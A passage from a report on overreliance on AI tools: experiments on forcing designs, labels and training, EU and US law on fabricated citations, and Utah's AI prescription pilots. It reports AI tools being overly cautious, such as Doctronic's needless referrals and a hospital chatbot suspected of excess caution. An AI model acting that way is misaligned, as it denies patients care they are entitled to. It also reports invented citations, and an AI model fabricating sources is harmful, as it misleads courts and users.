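When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people given the immediate suggestion followed it 64% of the time and chose the right ingredient 8% of the time. People in the forcing designs followed it 48% of the time and chose the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI got 49% right on the same questions, so forcing prevented a little under half of the drop in accuracy.

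The paper doesn't give separate results for questions on which the AI was right, but they can be worked out from its averages. Overall accuracy at picking the ingredient was 56% with immediate suggestions and 57% with forcing. Given the results above, accuracy where the AI was right must have been about 72% with immediate suggestions and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points on the rest, though the drop could be due to chance. If these rates held for a tool that was wrong only 10% of the time, forcing would make people slightly less accurate overall. It is best suited to unreliable tools, or to tasks where accepting an error is much worse than rejecting a right answer.

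People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no more difficult. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, though these differences could be due to chance. Across the whole experiment, people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong, so a company that chose a design by user ratings could end up with one that lets more errors through. When the AI was wrong, forcing clearly helped people who enjoy demanding thought to find the best substitution (from 2% to 11%). The gain for everyone else was smaller (from 3% to 6%) and could be due to chance.

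Requiring approval is a milder form of friction. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, built a tool called CoSLR that drafts systematic literature reviews. The researcher has to approve the search strategy, choose the papers and approve the final report before the work can continue. After about 15 minutes with it, 35% of 63 users reported high trust in AI summaries without additional checking. Those who expected the tool to save more time tended to trust unchecked summaries more.

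The study had no group without checkpoints and didn't record whether anyone checked anything, so it can't show that the checkpoints failed. Fifteen minutes was also too short to verify a literature review. But someone can pass an approval step with a click. Having to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion at least gives people their own answer to compare with it.

### Training and AI-use labels

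Training could teach people which questions to take elsewhere. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues tested a short animation and a set of images on Australians who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Their analysis covered 592 people. On a five-point scale, the average intention to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems was 2.42 with the animation, 2.69 with the images and 3.12 with neither. Intentions for lower-risk questions didn't change.

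A good remedy should have this kind of selective effect, but the effect here was on what people said they would ask, not on which answers they would believe. In the trial that NEJM Clinician describes, even a 20-hour course didn't fully protect doctors from planted errors.

Labels disclosing the use of AI, which China has required since September 2025, don't show how reliable a text is. Suppose 90% of a website's AI-written articles and 90% of its human-written ones are accurate. The label then gives readers no reason to trust one kind less than the other. If the AI articles were less accurate, the label would justify some extra doubt, but it wouldn't help readers tell which of those articles were wrong. In a chatbot, AI writes every answer, so a label can't help users tell which answers are more reliable.

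Altay and Gilardi found that an AI label lowered belief in both true and false headlines. *See, trust, and interact* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 60 Chinese high school students as they looked at news posts with AI-generated pictures and at replies from AI bots. A simple label reduced trust in the news posts and willingness to share them, but increased trust in the bots. A more detailed label strongly reduced willingness to share the news posts and slightly reduced trust in the bots. These differences are uncertain because each group had only about 20 students, but they suggest that disclosing AI origin can either raise or lower trust.

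Chen and colleagues cite work by Wittenberg and colleagues in which the label "AI-generated" reduced trust in social media images less than labels implying that an image was manipulated or false. The second kind of label does concern reliability, but someone has to check the image before applying it.

### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by how strong the evidence is that they reduce acceptance of wrong answers without reducing acceptance of right ones. A remedy can rank low because experiments found little benefit or because nobody has tested it properly.

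| Rank | Remedy | Effect on accepting wrong answers | Effect on accepting right answers | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate feedback | Large fall | Rise | Rare in everyday use |
| 2 | Sources and matching passages | Fall | Rise in one experiment, apparent fall in another | People have to read them |
| 3 | Cognitive forcing | Fall | Possibly a small fall | Less useful with accurate tools |
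| 4 | Confidence scores | Fall if the scores separate right from wrong | Rise if they do | Bad scores mislead, and few tests include a group without scores |
| 5 | Warnings about particular failures | Fall | Unclear | Few experiments |
| 6 | General disclaimers | Small fall or none | Unclear | May lose effect with repetition |
| 7 | Training | Not measured against an untrained group | Not measured against an untrained group | Evidence mostly about intentions |
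| 8 | AI-use labels | Fall or no change | Similar fall or no change | Origin isn't reliability |

Confidence scores could rank higher on this list for a particular tool if someone first measured how well its scores separate right answers from wrong ones on the task at hand. Users can't easily measure this themselves, and most participants in Li and colleagues' first experiment didn't notice when the scores were inaccurate.

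## Laws, professional rules and independent testing

Companies that sell AI tools can measure the accuracy of the tools' confidence scores and citations more easily than users can, and lawmakers could make them publish the results. Few laws require this yet. Most either require someone to disclose the use of AI or make the user responsible for checking its work.

### Disclosing the use of AI

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act contains some of the broadest disclosure duties. Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it's obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, pictures, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Organisations that publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. The law firm Cobalt explains that organisations publishing AI-written text on matters of public interest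 must do the same. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), the fine for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing, but left most of Article 50 on schedule.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Disclosing chatbots, deepfakes and AI-written public-interest text | 2 August 2026 |
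| Marking output, for systems already on the market by then | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for standalone high-risk systems, including human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The duty to disclose AI-written text has an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Similarly, California has required clinics since January 2025 to include a disclaimer when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health, unless a licensed professional has read the message. These exceptions make the label slightly more informative, because a labelled text may have had no human review. But an unlabelled text may have had only a quick glance, and Deloitte's staff missed invented references in AI output they said they had reviewed.

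Other state laws are narrower. Utah requires businesses to tell customers they are talking to AI if they clearly ask. In some high-risk conversations, licensed professionals must disclose this without being asked. California's AI Transparency Act, which lawmakers delayed until 2 August 2026, requires large providers to offer disclosures for pictures, video and audio, but not for text.

None of these duties involves an error rate, so the labels don't show which texts are reliable. Disclosure can still serve other purposes, such as making it harder to impersonate someone.

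### Duties on users

The AI Act is unusual in naming a psychological bias. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their output and stay aware of automation bias. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is a sensible way to get independent checks, provided the second person doesn't defer to the first.

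Awareness of automation bias does little to prevent it. The doctors who followed errors planted in GPT-4o's output had taken a 20-hour course on AI. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, argues that the Act puts too much of the burden on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can describe the bias in a manual, but the hospital or police force decides how many cases an employee must review in an hour.

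Employers will have to assign oversight of high-risk AI systems to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. This rule has been postponed, as has Article 14. The July amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support their learning.

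Lawyers already have stricter duties, whatever tool they use. In a formal opinion of July 2024, the American Bar Association advised them to verify AI output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. The opinion isn't binding, but it interprets professional rules that most states have adopted in some form. In England, the High Court held in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It listed penalties ranging from public criticism to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It also said that guidance alone was not enough and that the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps to ensure compliance.

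The Supreme Court of Florida (2026) set a more precise duty in *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*. From 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing is stating that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves. After giving the signer a chance to respond, a judge can impose penalties including a reprimand, costs and dismissal of the case.

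Signers also represent that there are good grounds for the document, but only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief". The new clause is stricter because it has no such qualification. An honest belief that a case exists doesn't make the statement true, though it might persuade a judge to be lenient. In *Mata*, Peter LoDuca read the filing for style and trusted his colleague on the rest, which would plainly have breached this rule.

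Florida's court also barred local courts from requiring people to disclose their use of AI or separately certify the accuracy of their filings. Several local courts had imposed such requirements, and their rules differed. The new rule is more useful than a disclosure rule because whether a cited case exists matters more to a judge than which program suggested it. But it covers only legal authorities, so it wouldn't have applied to the witnesses ChatGPT invented in the New Mexico murder appeal. The Daily Record (2026) reports that New York has also added AI-specific requirements to its court rules.

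### Whether sanctions deter

A sanction gives lawyers a reason to check citations only if they think a mistake is possible. Suppose that checking a brief's citations costs $100 of a lawyer's time and that a court would punish half of all fabricated citations with the $5,000 fine from *Mata*. Checking then pays for itself only if the lawyer thinks the brief has at least a 4% chance of containing a fabricated citation. If bad publicity raises the total cost of being punished to $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.4%. No fine is large enough to make checking seem worthwhile to a lawyer who thinks the tool can't invent cases, though reading about someone else's fine might change that lawyer's mind.

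The evidence on whether this works is poor. Pfefferkorn points out that Charlotin's database gained dozens of cases after the Bar Association's opinion, but there might have been more without it. Five lawyers appeared in more than one of her 114 cases, including one who appeared in four within 30 days, but some of them may have filed the later documents before anyone punished them for the earlier ones. Kathleen Wilson's case is clearer because she cited more invented cases two months after apologising to a judge, but one lawyer's behaviour doesn't show how most people respond.

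Charlotin's quarterly counts fell during 2026, which could reflect deterrence, better models or late reporting. Researchers could test for deterrence more reliably by comparing Florida's state courts before and after June 2026 with courts in states that didn't change their rules. They would need to search the filings directly, because a new sanctions rule could make judges report more of the fabrications they find.

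Professional discipline doesn't apply to most of the people involved. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Charlotin had recorded 1,058 American cases by the start of June, about 60% of them involving people without lawyers. Florida's rule covers people without lawyers, but many won't know about it until a judge asks about a citation.

### Duties on companies that sell AI

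Consumer protection law already prohibits false claims about accuracy. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general text. The commission's order bars the company from making such claims without reliable evidence.

Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a tool that summarises patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate, which the company denied. Under a 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises. Supporting the original claim with 95% confidence would have required checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors.

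These actions protect buyers from false numbers, but a company that publishes no error rate has nothing to correct. The actions may even discourage companies from publishing one.

Since January 2026, California has barred companies from giving an AI product a title or wording that implies a licensed health professional is providing the advice. This could matter most when users don't know they are talking to a machine. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, people who knew they were dealing with an AI found an "AI nurse" no more credible than ChatGPT.

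The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted software that advises health professionals from this regulation if, among other conditions, they can review the basis for a recommendation and so don't have to rely primarily on it. But being able to review the basis doesn't guarantee good judgement. The dermatology doctors who read passages that seemed to support a wrong answer mostly abandoned their own correct answers.

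Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for this exemption. But whether it counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it for, and OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. People still ask it about their symptoms, so a company can benefit from users' reliance while officially advising against it.

Liability could give companies a stronger reason to reduce errors. A new EU directive treats software as a product and makes its producer liable if a defect injures someone, even if the producer wasn't careless. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, so courts haven't decided when a chatbot's wrong answer would count as a defect. It excludes purely financial losses, so someone who loses money because of bad tax advice would have to rely on other laws.

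### What a reliability label should state

The legal databases Westlaw and Lexis now put warnings on rulings that discuss suspected fabrications. These warnings concern reliability rather than origin. When Judge Castel attached the invented *Varghese* decision to his ruling in *Mata*, both databases initially copied its text into their collections and added links to its citations. By June 2026, according to UNC Law Library, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, as an example of the danger. Lexis was then planning to let readers jump to the suspect citation in a ruling and see what was wrong with it. Such warnings are useful because they identify a particular error, but someone has to find the error first.

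For a whole tool, the closest equivalent is a standard set of test results. The AI Act will require the instructions for a high-risk system to state how accurate the system was in testing and what could reduce its accuracy. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, this part of the Act now applies to standalone systems from December 2027. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, which may not pass them on to the people the system affects. Most providers of standalone systems will be able to assess their own compliance without an outside auditor.

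Since 2025, US rules have required makers of certified health-record software to give hospitals a standard set of facts about its built-in predictive tools. In December 2025, the US health department proposed removing the requirement. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, has published a voluntary template for disclosing such facts.

The following label is for an imaginary symptom checker. Doctors who didn't see the tool's advice decided which cases were emergencies.

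| Fact | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Deciding whether an adult with new symptoms needs emergency care |
| Population | 1,000 British adults with their own symptoms, of whom 50 had an emergency |
| Method | Patients used the tool without help, and the figures are for their final decisions |
| Missed emergencies | 5 of 50 (10%, 95% confidence interval 3% to 22%) |
| False alarms | 95 of 950 (10%) |
| Comparison | A similar group using a search engine missed 12 of 50 emergencies, with the same rate of false alarms |
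| Version and date | Version 4.2, September 2026 |
| Known failures | Three of the five missed emergencies were breathing problems that patients described as a cold |
| Not tested | Children, pregnant women, languages other than English |
| Tester | A university hospital with no financial interest in the tool |

The label doesn't give overall accuracy, which would be 90%. A tool that never advised anyone to seek emergency care would score higher, at 95%, because 950 of the 1,000 people didn't need it. Separate rates for missed emergencies and false alarms show that such a tool misses every emergency.

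The mix of patients also affects how often a decision that a case is an emergency is correct. In this test, patients decided that 140 cases were emergencies, and 45 of them (32%) were. If only 1% of users had an emergency and the two error rates stayed the same, only about 8% of these decisions would be correct. A buyer therefore can't predict from the error rates alone how many needless trips to hospital the tool will cause.

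The most important line on an AI tool's label may be the one that says how the tool was tested. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, models tested alone scored far higher than the people who used them. A company could truthfully print the model's own score on a label, and most readers would assume it applied to their own use of the tool.

A label should also change as failures come to light, which requires a way to collect reports of them. The AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported, usually within 15 days, but only for high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems don't apply yet. Unofficial counts of fabricated citations disagree. In the first week of June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 rulings and Westlaw on 797. Such counts can reveal new kinds of failure, but they can't give an error rate without the number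 of times people used the tool.

### Utah's staged pilots

Utah is testing a way to build an AI tool's record before fully relying on the tool. The state can suspend some of its rules for a company that agrees to supervised conditions, and in 2026 it did so for Nolla Health, whose app prescribes creams and other topical treatments to adults with acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A doctor first approves every prescription for 100 patients. The AI then issues prescriptions itself for 500 patients, and doctors review its decisions daily. After that, doctors review a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

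To keep the risks low, the designers limited the AI to choosing from preapproved treatments, using photographs and answers to set questions. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

The first stage is good at catching common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a harmful choice for one patient in 200, there would be a 61% chance that the first 100 patients included no such case. With 500 patients, that chance falls to 8%. Reviewing weekly samples catches errors more slowly. Suppose the app issues 500 prescriptions a week, 1% are wrong, and doctors review 20. They have about an 18% chance of seeing an error in any one week and 87% over ten weeks, by which time the app would have issued about 50 wrong prescriptions. That many errors may be acceptable for acne cream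 but not for blood thinners.

Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. But clinicians can agree with a wrong recommendation, especially if they see it before making up their minds. The radiologists who saw wrong suggestions about mammograms often agreed with them. Doctors could instead choose a treatment for some patients before seeing the AI's choice, and the company could check a few months later whether the patients' skin had improved.

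An older Utah pilot shows how much the counting method matters. Since January 2026, a company called Doctronic has used AI to handle renewal requests for about 190 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when doctors still reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. The figure rises to 97% if approval by either of two doctors is enough to count a renewal as appropriate. But the second doctor looked only at cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. A fairer check would also have sent the second doctor some of the renewals the first had approved.

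The AI referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor instead of recommending renewal. Doctors called 31% of its clinical referrals overly cautious. If that rate held for all referrals, about nine in every 100 requests were referred needlessly. Another six or seven were renewals that the first doctor questioned. One of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would reduce needless referrals but could also let through more renewals that a doctor would have stopped.

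Doctronic's own doctors did all these reviews, though the state has started an independent one. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't show that a tool is safe to use without a doctor, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. A doctor who sees only the information the AI has collected might also miss the decline and would then agree with the AI.

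The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is more cautious than Doctronic in its update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office had no robust evidence of benefits. Outside testers had found possible ways to manipulate the system.

Accounts of the next stage differ. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes doctors reviewing the AI's output in real time for 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase. Checking 10% of cases would provide much less evidence about rare errors.

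Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot's suspension. The state replied a day later in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The pilot continued, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

It is also uncertain how federal law applies. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can suspend its own rules but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needed the FDA's permission. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the refill programme.

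### Objections to testing and labels

Good tests are expensive because serious errors are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a symptom checker misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, testers would need about 300 emergencies with no misses. If 5% of users have an emergency, testers would have to recruit about 6,000 people. Even the difference between five and 12 missed emergencies on the imaginary label could be due to chance. A small company with a better product may not be able to afford the bigger trials that a large company can. Regulators could limit the cost by requiring such trials only where a mistake can seriously hurt someone, or by paying for a shared test that any company could use.

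Tests also go out of date. A trial with patients can take a year, and the model may change several times before anyone publishes the results. Testers can quickly rerun a fixed set of cases on each new version, but they need to keep the cases secret so that developers can't train on them. This would detect a sudden drop in the tool's own performance but not a change in how people use it, so a new trial with patients would still be necessary from time to time.

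Such labels can be useful even though few patients would read them. Google's users rarely click the sources in AI summaries, and a table of error rates is less inviting than a link. But a hospital's purchasing department can read a label on behalf of thousands of patients, and a journalist can compare the labels of competing products. The Australian department that hired Deloitte could have asked Deloitte for the error rate of its citation tool if such figures had been customary.

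The most serious objection to all these measures is that they could lead people to underuse good tools. A patient who reads that a symptom checker misses 10% of emergencies may go back to a search engine that misses 24%. The label therefore needs to compare the tool with what people would otherwise use. The law also encourages underuse, because courts punish lawyers for citing invented cases but seldom for overlooking a real case that an AI tool would have found. Companies may respond by making their products more cautious than patients need. Chen and colleagues suspected that the chatbot in their hospital trial was too cautious, and Doctronic's doctors thought many of its AI's referrals were unnecessary. To detect underuse, regulators have to count the right answers that people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.
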